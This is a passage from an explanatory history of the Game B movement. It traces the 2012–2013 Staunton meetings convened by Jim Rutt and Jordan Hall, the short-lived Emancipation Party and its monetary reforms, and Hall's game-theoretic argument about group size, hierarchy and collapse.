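# The origins of Game B in the Staunton meetings of 2012 and 2013

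## Who started Game B, and when did they meet?

Game B is the name that a small group of entrepreneurs and scientists gave, in the early 2010s, to a cooperative civilisation they hoped would replace the present one. The name now also refers to the movement seeking that civilisation. The group called the present social order Game A, and believed that it runs on rivalry and will eventually destroy itself. Two businessmen, Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall, brought the group together. It met in Staunton, a small city in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley, and at first set out to found a political party. Almost everything known about the meetings comes from what Rutt and Hall told interviewers from 2019 onwards, at least six years later. Their accounts agree in outline but differ on details, including the year the meetings began.

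### Two trustees of the Santa Fe Institute

Rutt, who died on 27 May 2026 at the age of 72 (Rowson, 2026), spent most of his working life in publishing and the early internet. Between 1992 and 1999 he was a senior figure in the publishing group Thomson's move online, according to Life Itself's biographical interview *Jim Rutt*. In 1999 he became chief executive of Network Solutions, the company that then registered internet addresses ending in .com, .net and .org. He negotiated its $15 billion sale to Verisign and left in 2001, according to *Jim Rutt*, Virginia Tech's memorial page for a former adviser.

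He then turned to research at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, the home of complexity science, which studies how complex things arise from simple ones. Rutt illustrated this with the human body, in which atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells, and cells make up the tissues and organs of a person, who belongs to an ecosystem. He was a researcher in residence from 2002 to 2004, then a trustee, and finally chairman of the board, from 2009 according to Life Itself or 2010 according to Virginia Tech. He told the hosts of the podcast No Way Out that he stepped down in 2012, moved back to Virginia and helped to start Game B. In June 2019 he began a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, whose transcripts contain much of the evidence about the early group. Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt* says he was still working on a book about Game B at the end of his life.

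Hall, who went by Jordan Greenhall when the group was meeting, was a younger technology entrepreneur. America 2's *Part Six*, an article that draws on a September 2025 interview with Rutt, credits him with developing DivX, a format for compressing video. He and Rutt met as members of the Santa Fe Institute's board of trustees.

Rutt and Hall came to doubt the social order separately. Rutt dated his doubts to about 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a multinational publisher and began to think that the system he worked in gave most people a poor life. In the Denizen podcast episode *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, he said that he saw the problem then but had no solution. Complexity science later gave him a way to think about how societies change. It also made him cautious, because everyone in a society acts strategically and so nobody can predict very well what it will do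 next. In August 2019, on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 8 — Jordan “Greenhall” Hall*), Hall traced his inquiry to the financial crisis of 2008, in which he also saw Western political systems starting to break down.

Rutt and Hall had exchanged little more than greetings until about 2008, when they talked for hours after a trustees' meeting. Rutt told Denizen that the conversation lasted three or four hours. In a 2020 online discussion on a forum called The Stoa, which he republished as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Bonus*, he said it lasted about six. Both times he described his shock at finding someone who saw the world as he did. An exchange he remembered from early in their acquaintance illustrates their common ground. Rutt said that when he went into business in 1975, most of the people he dealt with would pass up a profit if they thought the means wrong. Hall, who had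 started in about 1994, replied, as Rutt recalled, that by then the notion was laughable.

### The Rutt Doc and the first meeting

They kept up the conversation, on and off, for three or four years. In 2012 Rutt wrote down his ideas in a long paper that members of the group called the Rutt Doc, or "the tome". He has given its length as both 64 and 65 pages. His descriptions of its contents differ more. America 2 presents it as a new design for the monetary system of the United States, with possible effects beyond that. On Denizen, Rutt called it a brain dump, only somewhat organised, about what was wrong with society and what might put it right. The two descriptions are compatible if money was the core of a wider argument.

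Hall received the paper first. He suggested bringing in a friend, the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein, whom Rutt described to America 2 as "the third atom in the molecule". Rutt also sent the paper to a few others, and their replies encouraged him. The group discussed it by email, then moved to a private forum on Basecamp, an online service for running group projects. At some point they decided they had to meet face to face.

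Rutt estimated that eight or nine people flew to Virginia for the first meeting. By his account, they arrived without a settled plan, discussed what to do, and decided to start a political party, although none of them knew anything about political parties. This became the Emancipation Party. From then on the members recruited others, worked online between meetings, and returned to Staunton about every six weeks, a few from abroad. The group had offices in the city, where members worked out many of their ideas on a 24-foot whiteboard. Rutt thought the group had 25 or 30 core members by the time it launched the party.

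### September 2012 or 2013?

On Denizen, Rutt said the first meeting was in September 2012 and the party launched late that year. America 2, which also relies on Rutt, dates all five numbered gatherings, Staunton I to V, to 2013. Hall also spoke about the meetings on The Jim Rutt Show in November 2019, and Rebel Wisdom, a British media company that filmed interviews about Game B that year, published a short summary of the history with its film.

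| Account | Date of the meetings | Other dates |
|---|---|---|
| Rutt on Denizen | First meeting in September 2012; about five meetings in nine months | Party launch in late 2012 |
| Rutt's 2025 interview with America 2 | Staunton I to V during 2013, every six weeks or so | Rutt Doc in 2012; Staunton VI called off, August 2013 |
| Rutt on The Stoa in 2020, from The Jim Rutt Show | None given | Party's written work in 2012; Hall's original concept in January 2013 |
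| Hall in November 2019 on The Jim Rutt Show | About six years earlier, so around 2013 | None given |
| Rebel Wisdom | First gathering in 2013 | End of the in-person project after a year |

The figures in the first row do not quite fit together. Jenny Stefanotti, the host of Denizen, suggested that there were five meetings, six weeks apart, over about nine months, and Rutt replied that this was about right. But five meetings at six-week intervals take less than six months. If they began in September 2012, they ended by the middle of March 2013, five months before Rutt called off the sixth meeting in August. If they did fill nine months, they ended around June 2013, which leaves a shorter gap before August, but the meetings were about ten weeks apart.

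The dates in America 2 fit one of Rutt's recollections but conflict with others. Counting back from August 2013 in six-week steps puts Staunton I in about January 2013. Rutt recalled on The Stoa that Hall set out his original concept that month. The count is approximate because the article's wording leaves unclear whether August was the month of the planned meeting or of the decision to drop it. However, Rutt twice dated the party's work to 2012, and he said clearly on Denizen that the idea of a party came out of the first in-person meeting. A group that first met in January 2013 could not have launched that party in late 2012.

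The chronology that fits most of the testimony therefore starts with a gathering in Staunton in September 2012, followed by the party's launch at the end of that year, the beginning of the turn towards Game B in January 2013, and the last meeting by that summer. On this reading, most of the 2013 dates refer to Game B, and the 2012 dates refer to the group. This fits Hall's recollections quite well. In August 2019 he said that he and Rutt arrived at their statement of the problem in "2013 or so", and Rutt agreed. Three months later he described meetings at which people were already talking about Game B and working out its language. Neither remark rules out an earlier meeting about a party. It remains unclear whether the gatherings of autumn 2012 count among Staunton I to V or came before the numbering began, and neither man seems to have explained this.

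Game B probably started in 2012. Virginia Tech's page also lists Rutt as co-founder of a "Game-B Network" in 2012, and on No Way Out he linked the start of Game B to his departure from the Santa Fe chairmanship that year. These sources are hardly independent, since the first is a biographical note of the kind people usually supply themselves and the second is Rutt. Only Rutt gives the month as September. The only outsider to offer a date is the writer Lydia Laurenson, who recalled in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building* (2026) that she met Rutt at a Game B dinner in 2013. Her account supports the view that the name was in use by then, but it is not evidence about autumn 2012. A dated email or a message from the Basecamp forum would settle the matter.

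### Who belonged to the group

No attendance list is known for any of the meetings. Rutt and Hall were certainly there, since Rutt convened the group and remembered Hall at the whiteboard, drawing what became Game B as a ramp leading up to the party. The other members probably came to Staunton too, because Rutt named them as part of the original team, but this does not show who was among the first eight or nine.

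Bret Weinstein has the strongest claim of these, as the third person in the conversation from the time of the Rutt Doc. On the DarkHorse Podcast, which he hosts, he mentioned having once written a "Declaration of Interdependence", a sort of forerunner of Game B that tried to define the rules of a functional society. Thor Muller, a technology entrepreneur, proposed making Game B the project's official name, and Rutt called him one of its co-founders. On The Stoa, Rutt named two more, John Wilkins and Mike Needham. He described Wilkins as one of two evolutionary scientists on the original team, and Needham, Hall and himself as among several business executives with a background in marketing. With Rutt and Hall, these four make up six of the 25 or 30 people in the core group. Rutt estimated that the wider community, mostly online, never exceeded about a hundred people.

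The transcript gives the second evolutionary scientist in that passage as "Eric Weinstein", but either Rutt or the transcriber almost certainly confused Eric, a mathematician, with his brother Bret, an evolutionary biologist. The show labels the transcript as rough and unrevised. Later the same year, Rutt told the journalist David Fuller that he knew Bret quite well and Eric only a little, and that his conversations with Eric had mostly been about science (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 007*). He would hardly have described a founding member that way.

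Eric Weinstein had some influence on the ideas, though the evidence for it is thin. America 2 mentions his influence on the Game B discussions but gives no example. Hall gave one in November 2019, when he argued that everybody is already playing Game B, most of them at "level zero", and credited Weinstein with teaching him this way of framing a problem, which comes from mathematics. That example concerns Hall's later thinking and isn't evidence that Weinstein attended the Staunton meetings.

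It is less clear whether Heather Heying, who is married to Bret Weinstein, attended. In the same conversation with Fuller, Rutt said that some members of the "intellectual dark web" had been working on Game B since 2012. Fuller counted Heying and both Weinstein brothers as members of this group, a loose set of academics and podcasters critical of orthodox opinion that got its label in 2018. Rutt may have meant to include Heying, but he gave no names, and no statement by him or Hall that she took part has turned up.

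### Was Daniel Schmachtenberger a founder?

Many people discover Game B through Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about the risk of civilisational collapse and is often described as one of Game B's founders. There is no known direct statement from him, Rutt or Hall on whether he attended the Staunton meetings, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that he joined later.

Stefanotti addressed this most directly when she introduced the Denizen episode. She said Hall counts as a founder because he was part of the conversations from the start, whereas Schmachtenberger joined Hall and the philosopher Forrest Landry in developing the ideas after the first group had disbanded. This is her account rather than her guests', but she had interviewed both of them about this history. America 2 gives a similar sequence. Schmachtenberger first appears in 2014, when he and Hall founded Neurohacker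 Collective, a company selling supplements meant to sharpen thinking. He later worked with Hall, Landry and others on what Rutt and Bret Weinstein called the San Diego interpretation of Game B.

The way Rutt spoke to the two men in August 2019 also suggests a difference between them. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7 — Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he introduced Schmachtenberger as an independent thinker whose work he had followed for some time, and later mentioned that he too had "worked on some of it", meaning the design of a new social order. In the next episode, he and Hall reminisced about the original attempt and how it fell apart. People don't usually say they follow the work of someone who helped found their own project, although a podcast introduction is weak evidence.

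The DarkHorse Podcast provides evidence in both directions. In a conversation recorded after the summer of 2020, Schmachtenberger said that Hall had introduced him to Bret Weinstein, and Weinstein remarked that he and Schmachtenberger had not spent all that much time together. That would be an odd thing to say if they had both attended a series of small meetings. But Hall could have introduced them in Staunton as easily as anywhere else, and Schmachtenberger also mentioned working with a number of people, including Weinstein, on the common causes of catastrophic risks. He gave no date for this work and did not connect it with Staunton, and it may well belong to the later period.

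He was probably not at the meetings. Stefanotti's test for a founder is presence from the start, which would exclude him. He is a founder only if Game B means the body of theory that he, Hall and Landry developed after the Staunton group dispersed.

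## What was the Emancipation Party, and why did it fail to attract members?

The Emancipation Party was a short-lived American political party that Rutt, Hall and their colleagues launched in late 2012 with a programme of about ten reforms. It grew out of the Rutt Doc's plan for a new monetary system, which Rutt says everyone in the group accepted.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 158*, Rutt told Remzi Bajrami that four years of research on money, from 2008 to 2012, had led him to Game B. He said he had read 150 to 200 books and 500 scientific papers on the topic and had written computer simulations. The chapter list of Life Itself's interview dates the start of the research to 2007 or 2008. This research makes it more likely that money was the core of the Rutt Doc, as America 2 states. But Rutt explained his objections to the present system in podcasts recorded years after the party,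 so they are only a guide to the thinking behind the 2012 proposal.

### How banks create money

Under fractional-reserve banking, a bank keeps a fraction of its deposits in reserve and lends the rest. Suppose the law requires banks to hold 10 per cent, and someone deposits $1,000 in cash. The bank keeps $100 and lends $900. The borrower spends the $900, and whoever receives it deposits it in a bank, which keeps $90 and lends $810.

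| Round | New deposit | Kept in reserve | Lent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| 2 | $900 | $90 | $810 |
| 3 | $810 | $81 | $729 |
| All rounds together | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

Every depositor still has the full sum in their account, so $1,000 of cash now supports $10,000 of spendable money. *Colloquium* (2009), a survey of statistical models of money, wealth and income, gives the textbook formula M = B/R, where M is the total, B is the initial amount of money and R is the required reserve ratio. Economists call 1/R the money multiplier, which is 10 in this example.

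The round-by-round story is a simplification. As the article *"Loanable Funds Theory" of Banking is Wrong* explains, a bank that meets the reserve requirement can lend without waiting for deposits. It creates new money by adding the loan to the borrower's account. Rutt thought very few people understood this. He told Bajrami that banks create about 90 per cent of the money in circulation in the United States and 95 per cent in the United Kingdom. In the example, loans also account for 90 per cent of the money, or $9,000 of the $10,000. Rutt also said that when a borrower repays the principal of a loan, that money disappears.

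### Rutt's objections

Rutt saw advantages in this system. He said American loans other than mortgages last three or four years on average, so borrowers are always repaying old loans while banks make new ones, often to a different industry. He thought this flexibility had helped finance industrialisation.

He objected to the effect on booms and recessions. When business is good, banks can earn more by lending more, so the money supply grows faster than the economy's capacity and prices rise. After the crash, banks overreact and call in loans, including sound ones, and money becomes scarce just when businesses need it. Because of the multiplier, the swing can be large. If nervous banks in the example hold 20 per cent in reserve, twice what the law requires, the same $1,000 of cash supports only $5,000 of deposits instead of $10,000.

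Rutt was fairly sure that booms and recessions would be much milder without fractional-reserve banking, which he traced to the Bank of England in 1694. *Colloquium* describes a 2008 simulation by Cockshott and Cottrell that gives the mechanism some support. In their model, the money supply rose to a limit, and then the economy crashed under its accumulated debt. The simulation doesn't show how much bank lending contributes to real recessions. Bajrami pointed out that credit lets people start producing things, so an economy without it would have less productive capacity. The case for replacing the system therefore depends partly on whether a steadier economy is worth some lost investment.

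In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 47*, Rutt raised a second problem, about interest, with the physicist Mark Burgess. When a bank lends someone $100,000 at 5 per cent to buy a house, it creates the $100,000 but not the $5,000 of interest due in the first year. Across the economy, borrowers then owe more money than exists. Some critics conclude that the banking system must keep growing or collapse. Rutt called this a "seeming anomaly" and asked Burgess for his view, so he may not have accepted the conclusion. But banks spend much of the interest they collect, on wages and dividends for example, and borrowers can earn that money back and use it for the next payment. The problem becomes serious only if lenders hoard what they receive.

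### What would have replaced bank money?

Rutt has called the 2012 design a precursor of "dividend money", a proposal he presented in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute and dated to 2015. He described dividend money to Bajrami as an alternative to the current combination of central banks and fractional-reserve banking.

The name suggests that new money would reach the public as an equal dividend to every citizen instead of as bank loans. If an economy of 100 people needed another $1,000, each person would receive $10 and nobody would owe a bank anything. If so, the plan deals with both of Rutt's problems, since the new money carries no interest and no bank can call it in. But this is an inference from the name of the later proposal, and the 2012 version may have worked differently.

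Dividend money probably still passed from buyer to seller, as ordinary money does. Bajrami wanted to abolish money that circulates this way. In his scheme, a central ledger credits people with a basic income and with payments for what they do, and the money vanishes when they spend it. Rutt said his own proposal reached a more conservative conclusion, and he tested Bajrami's with the example of two incompetent yoga teachers. Today their studio would run out of money and close. Rutt worried that under Bajrami's scheme they could keep getting paid without any customers. Bajrami replied that they would earn no bonus and that the community could take back the space. Rutt's underlying point was that circulating money carries information about what people want, and that an economy without it needs a substitute that works about as well.

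By then he also called dividend money "insufficient" and said he would now write something quite a bit more radical.

### The party's reforms

On Denizen, Rutt mentioned ten reforms and named five: a citizenship wage, a new monetary system, a better financial system, radical transparency and an end to the drug war. He said the group's written versions were still online.

The citizenship wage, he explained, was essentially a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In his conversation with Bajrami he suggested a simple way to finance it, though nothing connects this suggestion with the party's 2012 text. The government would charge a 15 per cent sales tax on everything and share out the proceeds equally. If the average person spends $40,000 a year, the tax raises $6,000 a head, and everyone receives that amount. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $3,000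 in tax and ends up $3,000 better off, while someone who spends $100,000 pays $15,000 and ends up $9,000 worse off.

Rutt thought the payment would be enough to live on. He put it at 12.75 per cent of national output per person (85 per cent of 15 per cent). With output at $80,000 a person, roughly the American figure in the early 2020s, that is $10,200 a year, which is below the official poverty line for someone living alone. Unless the tax were higher, the payment would only supplement other income.

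The party wanted both a new monetary system, which would change where money comes from, and a new financial system, which would change what banks and investors do with it. According to *Colloquium*, reserve requirements do not stabilise total debt, because they apply to deposits from the general public but not to those from corporations, and because derivatives and other instruments also create debt. A new way of issuing money could leave much of this debt creation untouched, which is a reason to treat the two systems separately.

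Rutt later told Bajrami that finance lost its last restraint when President Nixon took the United States off the gold standard in 1971, and that by 2006 finance, insurance and real estate accounted for 40 per cent of American corporate profits. He also thought that seeking a return on money within about three years shaped almost everything businesses did. These broad complaints suggest what he wanted financial reform to change, but not which rules the party proposed.

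Even less is clear about the other two reforms. "Radical transparency" usually means opening official decisions and records to the public, but Rutt didn't explain the term to Denizen. He also didn't explain what he meant by ending the drug war, the American campaign to suppress drugs through the criminal law. Ending it could mean anything from lighter penalties to full legalisation.

### The launch and the search for members

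If the first meeting took place in September 2012, the group had less than four months to prepare the launch. In that time its members wrote the platform and a series of policy statements, built a website and designed a membership scheme. Rutt told Denizen he was amazed, looking back, at how fast they had worked. He also said the membership scheme, under which members paid dues, had turned out to be too complicated.

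The party then had little success signing people up. Rutt's explanation was that older people liked it, while younger people distrusted a party that asked for dues. *Why a Political Party Repels the People It Represents* gives a broader explanation, that the party's positions closely matched the views of Millennials (born between about 1981 and 1996), but they rejected political parties as a form of organisation. It is an AI-assisted summary of ideas about Game B, so it is poor evidence of what happened in 2012.

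If dues kept young people away, free membership would have brought more of them in. If young people disliked parties in general, free membership would have made little difference. And if the scheme was too complicated, it should have put off some older people too.

No membership figures have come to light, so Rutt's explanation is untested and there is no way to choose between it and the alternatives. Rutt's estimates of the group's own size do not show how many outsiders joined the party or how old they were. The most useful evidence would be a list of sign-ups by age and a count of people who began to join but gave up when they reached the dues. The party would probably have struggled anyway, because its founders had no experience of party politics and winner-takes-all elections in the United States discourage people from supporting small parties.

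### Good ideas, naive strategy

Rutt still gave the programme's ideas an A+ when he spoke to Denizen, and said that the group had been well ahead of the curve. That is fair for basic income, which attracted much more attention over the following decade, although the idea was old and Alaska had paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982. It is less convincing for drug policy, because voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis in November 2012, at about the time the party launched.

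He was much more critical of the strategy. He said the group had naively thought it could take the existing nation-state and capitalist industry, "slap on ten reforms" and fix the world. He still believed the reforms would have changed some things, but he thought the group had underestimated how much society itself would have to change along with its institutions.

Rutt came to believe that party politics could not succeed at that time and would not have been enough even if it had. The party's poor recruitment is some evidence for the first belief but almost none for the second. He based the second on a wider argument that existing systems adapt too slowly to new technology and to the limits of what the earth can support, and that a party cannot fix this by passing laws.

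Basic income, one of the party's main reforms, illustrates the argument. Rutt told Bajrami on The Jim Rutt Show that it would make society somewhat fairer but would not slow the present system down. Bajrami reasoned, and Rutt agreed, that people with more money can buy more goods, and a basic income does nothing to make the production of those goods sustainable. By this standard, the reform could have worked as intended without solving the problem that worried Rutt most.

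The party faded as most of the group turned to Game B, which Hall had first drawn as a way into the party. Rutt was one of the few who remained interested, and he later discussed the party again as a guest on *Emancipation Party 2.0*, a podcast episode about political action inspired by Game B.

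## Where did the terms Game A and Game B come from, and what did they mean?

Rutt told America 2 in 2025 that Hall was the first to use both terms. Nobody came up with other words for the two ideas, and eventually Thor Muller suggested making Game B the project's official name. Rebel Wisdom also says the name came some time after the group first gathered. Neither source dates Muller's suggestion or explains the letters, although A and B bring to mind a default and an alternative, as in plan A and plan B.

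### From on-ramp to main project

Game B first meant the ramp up to the Emancipation Party in Hall's whiteboard drawing, a much smaller idea than a civilisation. Rutt told Denizen that the ramp interested him as a way into the party, but he didn't describe what people would have done on it. If this drawing was the concept that he elsewhere dated to January 2013, the party had only just launched, and an easier way in might have helped it recruit.

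As the ramp replaced the party as the group's main project, the aim widened from new laws to what Rutt called a "civilization-level social operating system". The phrase comes from the Denizen interview, so the group may not have used it in 2013. In the comparison, a law is like one computer program, while Game B would change the operating system that sets the terms for every program, including how people raise children, trade and make decisions together. Rutt pointed out that no elected party has the constitutional authority to do that.

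There is better evidence that the group's design principles date from then. In November 2019 Rutt recalled on The Jim Rutt Show that the original members had chosen three principles. Game B would have no hierarchy, work as a network, and be metastable, meaning that it could stay in balance for a very long time without being permanent. A later wiki, which Jenny Stefanotti read from on Denizen, lists four: self-organising, network-oriented, decentralised and metastable. Hall said that neither he nor Rutt had anything to do with the wiki, so it is better evidence of the later movement's beliefs than of the original group's.

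America 2 describes Game A as zero-sum and Game B as positive-sum. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player can win only what another loses, while in a positive-sum game everyone can gain. The zero-sum label doesn't fit Game A very well. Hall himself remarked in November 2019 that almost everyone alive is better off than Louis XIV, who had no antibiotics or indoor plumbing. A zero-sum economy could not have produced that improvement. The group's complaint makes more sense as a complaint about rivalry, in which people who could all gain by cooperating compete instead because each expects the others to compete.

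### The Deep Code project

Between Staunton III and Staunton V, Rutt asked Hall to take on what he called the Deep Code project. This was sometime between the end of 2012 and the summer of 2013, depending on when the numbered meetings began. Hall told Denizen that the project was like Game B's research and development. He wanted to know what Game A is, what it looks like, and whether a general model could explain it.

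The work convinced him that nobody could turn the present order around in time. He compared that order to a ship heading for an iceberg and began to think about how to build enough lifeboats. He said that between 2013 and 2018, new information repeatedly led him to shorten his estimate of the time left.

Hall gave his fullest account of the reasoning in August 2019, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*. He argued that small groups can control cheating but large ones cannot. Hierarchies let societies grow anyway and overpower small groups, but they eventually collapse. In his view, Game B therefore has to grow without the same flaw. He warned that most of this was rough at best and that a sizeable part was probably wrong.

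The question, at least, goes back to the meetings. By Hall and Rutt's account, the problem in about 2013 was how to keep the close cooperation of a small band while extending it, first beyond 150 people and eventually to 8 billion. Hall also said he had been telling the same story for about 15 years. That figure is probably loose, since it would date the story to 2004, four years before the financial crisis that he said began his inquiry. Some of the language is later. In November 2019, Hall credited the description of Game A as self-terminating to his friend Daniel, presumably Schmachtenberger, who seems to have begun working with him only after Staunton.

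### Why would group size matter?

Hall's story starts with bands of hunter-gatherers. He and Rutt relied on the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed that a person can keep track of only about 150 relationships, a figure now called Dunbar's number. Rutt said that bands approaching this size almost always split. Hall argued that members of a band know each other well enough to notice and punish cheats, including those who shirk and those who try to dominate. Drawing on Christopher Boehm's book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Rutt added that weapons helped bands restrain would-be bosses because two weaker men could use them to kill a dominant one.

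On Denizen, Hall used the prisoner's dilemma to explain what changes in larger groups. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, cheating earns more points whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

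The result can change if the players may meet again. Suppose there is a chance *p* of another round after each one, and the partner never again cooperates with someone who has cheated. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *p*). A player who cheats from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating scores at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so *p* must be at least one half. Cheating gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so an average of one later round is enough to cancel the gain.

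| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating | Total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 12 | 8 |
| 9/10 | 30 | 14 |

Hall's own example was tit-for-tat, a strategy of copying whatever the partner did last. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperating as soon as the partner does, so a cheat can alternate between cheating and cooperating. With these payoffs, the chance of another round has to be at least two thirds for steady cooperation to do as well as alternating.

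Group size affects that chance. Suppose people meet in random pairs, and each person has an average of 1,000 encounters left, with the same chance each time that it will be the last. In a group with 150 other members, the chance of meeting a particular partner again is 1,000/(1,000 + 150), or 87 per cent. In a town with 10,000 other people, it is 1,000/(1,000 + 10,000), or 9 per cent. By the first calculation, cooperation is advantageous in the group but not in the town.

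This supports Hall's general point but not the sharp change he described. He said that people in groups of up to 150 spontaneously adopt tit-for-tat, and that beyond that size they begin to cheat all the time. In the example, the change comes at 1,000 other people, and more encounters would raise that number. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if everyone in a small group expects everyone else to cheat, cheating is still each person's best choice.

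The figure of 150 therefore has to come from the limits of human memory, and the evidence for it is weak. Dunbar derived it by comparing brain size and group size in other primates and extending the trend to humans. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated this analysis with newer statistical methods in *'Dunbar's Number' Deconstructed* (2021). Their estimates of the average human group size ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method and data. The margins of error, which spanned 2 to 520 people, were so wide that the researchers thought it futile to name any one number.

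Hall and Rutt treated the figure as approximate. Rutt told Denizen there was a rough sense that 150 might be a good size for a Game B community, but that a community could perhaps be ten times larger. He also accepted that technology might raise the limit, and Hall said there are larger Dunbar numbers too. Their argument needs only some limit on how many people anyone can remember, so it doesn't depend on the figure being 150. But without a reliable figure, nobody can use the argument to predict when a growing community will start to have trouble.

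### Can strangers cooperate?

Stefanotti observed that in a small community someone is bound to know who stole from whom, and that societies needed courts and laws once they grew too large for this. Suppose a court in the example fines cheats 10 points and catches a quarter of them. The expected fine is 2.5 points, so cheating a cooperator earns 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cheating is then the worse choice even between strangers who will never meet again.

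Reputation can have a similar effect. If news of cheating reaches the whole town and nobody there will cooperate with the cheat again, what matters is the cheat's chance of meeting anyone at all, rather than the same victim. In the example, that chance is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. Credit records and customer reviews work roughly this way, although false or missing information makes them less effective.

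On The Jim Rutt Show in August 2019, Hall distinguished complicated systems, such as an airliner, which have a finite number of parts, from complex ones, such as a hummingbird, which keep changing in ways that nobody can list in advance. He argued that police forces and legal codes are complicated systems meant to manage complex human beings. People find gaps in the rules, officials add more rules to close them, and the additions create new gaps. Eventually some family or faction learns to profit from the gaps, and others follow.

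This fairly describes how tax codes grow, for example, but it doesn't show that the cheats must win. To deter cheating, courts only have to keep the expected penalty above the gain, and legislators can repeal bad rules as well as add new ones. Rutt also said in the same conversation that small bands raided and fought each other, often to extinction. A state that stops its villages from fighting has extended cooperation well beyond what a band could manage.

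### Hierarchy, rivalry and collapse

Hall argued that bands gave way to states when people could no longer move to empty land and their main problem became other people. Formal roles such as priest, king and soldier allowed strangers to work together, so a hierarchy could put far more people into a fight than a band could. Bands near a hierarchy had to join it, flee or build their own. On Denizen, Hall compared the change to turning humans into social insects, which gain numbers while each member loses abilities.

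As evidence, Hall cited the loss of about 90 per cent of male family lines around the time people took up farming. Geneticists have found a steep drop in the diversity of male lines between about 7,000 and 5,000 years ago, but this was well after farming began in the Middle East. They also disagree about whether war caused the drop, since inheritance and marriage customs could have had a similar effect.

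Hall then gave three reasons why hierarchies fall. The first is corruption, which he thought usually set in three or four generations after a Chinese dynasty began. The second, which he took from Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, is that societies solve problems by adding complexity and get less and less in return. Hall illustrated this with oil, which people in Pennsylvania could once collect with little more than a shovel and bucket, and which companies now extract from deep under the sea at great expense. The third is competition from neighbours, who can copy a society's inventions more cheaply than it can develop them, as the Germanic peoples did on Rome's borders.

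Technology was his fourth danger, and it makes the others worse. When Rome fell, the damage was regional and much of its knowledge survived elsewhere. Modern societies are connected worldwide and have weapons that could destroy them all. Rivalry prevents any one of them from slowing down. In November 2019 Hall gave the example of the race to build AI, in which researchers feel they must take risks they know are reckless or fall behind someone who will (The Jim Rutt Show).

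Hall's historical cases are too few and too selective to establish that every such society must collapse. Almost every institution ends eventually, as Rome and the Chinese dynasties did, so a prediction of collapse with no deadline can never be proved wrong. A proper test would compare many societies and ask whether the more hierarchical or more corrupt ones fell sooner. States also kept coming back after they collapsed, which Hall accepted, saying that Game A had evolved through its collapses. The claim that the next collapse could be the last therefore depends mostly on modern technology, for which ancient history is a poor guide. Hall also acknowledged that the nuclear powers had so far avoided destroying each other, which suggests that rivals can sometimes hold back.

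He made one prediction that can be checked. In August 2019 he expected China to be perhaps the last flowering of Game A and gave it about seven years. That period ended around August 2026, and the Chinese state was still in place that December. One missed forecast doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone can use the theory to predict how much time is left.

Rutt gave more weight to the natural world. On No Way Out in about 2023, he called the rise of rule by "the big man" a mistake, but conceded that it had worked better than many of the alternatives. He thought it could not continue because humanity had already passed some of the planet's limits. On Denizen he estimated that Americans, Canadians and Australians would have to cut what they take from the Earth by 80 per cent, and Europeans by perhaps 60 per cent. This case for replacing Game A doesn't depend on Dunbar's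 number or the fall of Rome. It supports reducing consumption, but it would take a further argument to show that only a new civilisation can do that.

### How could Game B win?

If hierarchies overpowered bands, they would presumably also overpower a kinder society that could not compete. Bret Weinstein, the evolutionary biologist in the group, stressed this need to compete. According to America 2, he thought people might eventually adopt whichever systems benefited society most, and that this called for more competitive designs. Stefanotti recalled him saying that Game B needed a competitive advantage over Game A. Neither source dates his remarks, but they fit the problem the group was working on in 2013.

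Hall proposed that Game B's advantage would be faster innovation. In November 2019 he argued on The Jim Rutt Show that bonuses and bosses suit factory production but hinder creative work, so a society without them should invent more. He imagined Game A starting with a million units of power and gaining 100,000 each period, while Game B started with only 10,000 but grew by 10 per cent each period. On these numbers, Game B overtakes Game A in the 71st period, with about 8.7 million units to 8.1 million.

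The result depends on Game A adding the same amount each time. A gain of 100,000 on a million is also 10 per cent, and if Game A kept growing at that rate, it would stay 100 times larger forever. Hall was only illustrating how a faster rate of growth can beat a head start. But his case for collapse relies on Game A's technology improving faster and faster, and it's hard to see why its power would then grow by only a fixed amount each time.

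Rutt expected the advantage to come from trust. On No Way Out, he described small communities and businesses growing inside Game A and outperforming companies whose members don't trust each other. His version is easier to test than Hall's because, if he is right, such a business should do better than similar firms long before a new civilisation exists.

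## Why did the group stop meeting, and how did the idea return?

The Staunton group stopped meeting in 2013 after its members split over whether to change institutions or people first and had no agreed way to settle the argument. Interest in Game B revived about four years later, probably because Bret Weinstein brought it to a much larger audience. Most of the people who then took it up had never been to Staunton.

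### Institutions or people first?

America 2 describes two factions that formed during the meetings of 2013. One wanted to design better systems, while the other expected personal growth and a shift in consciousness to change the world. Neither took much interest in the other's approach. In the *Transcript of Currents 056* from The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt recalled an "early ugly fight" that almost ended the movement.

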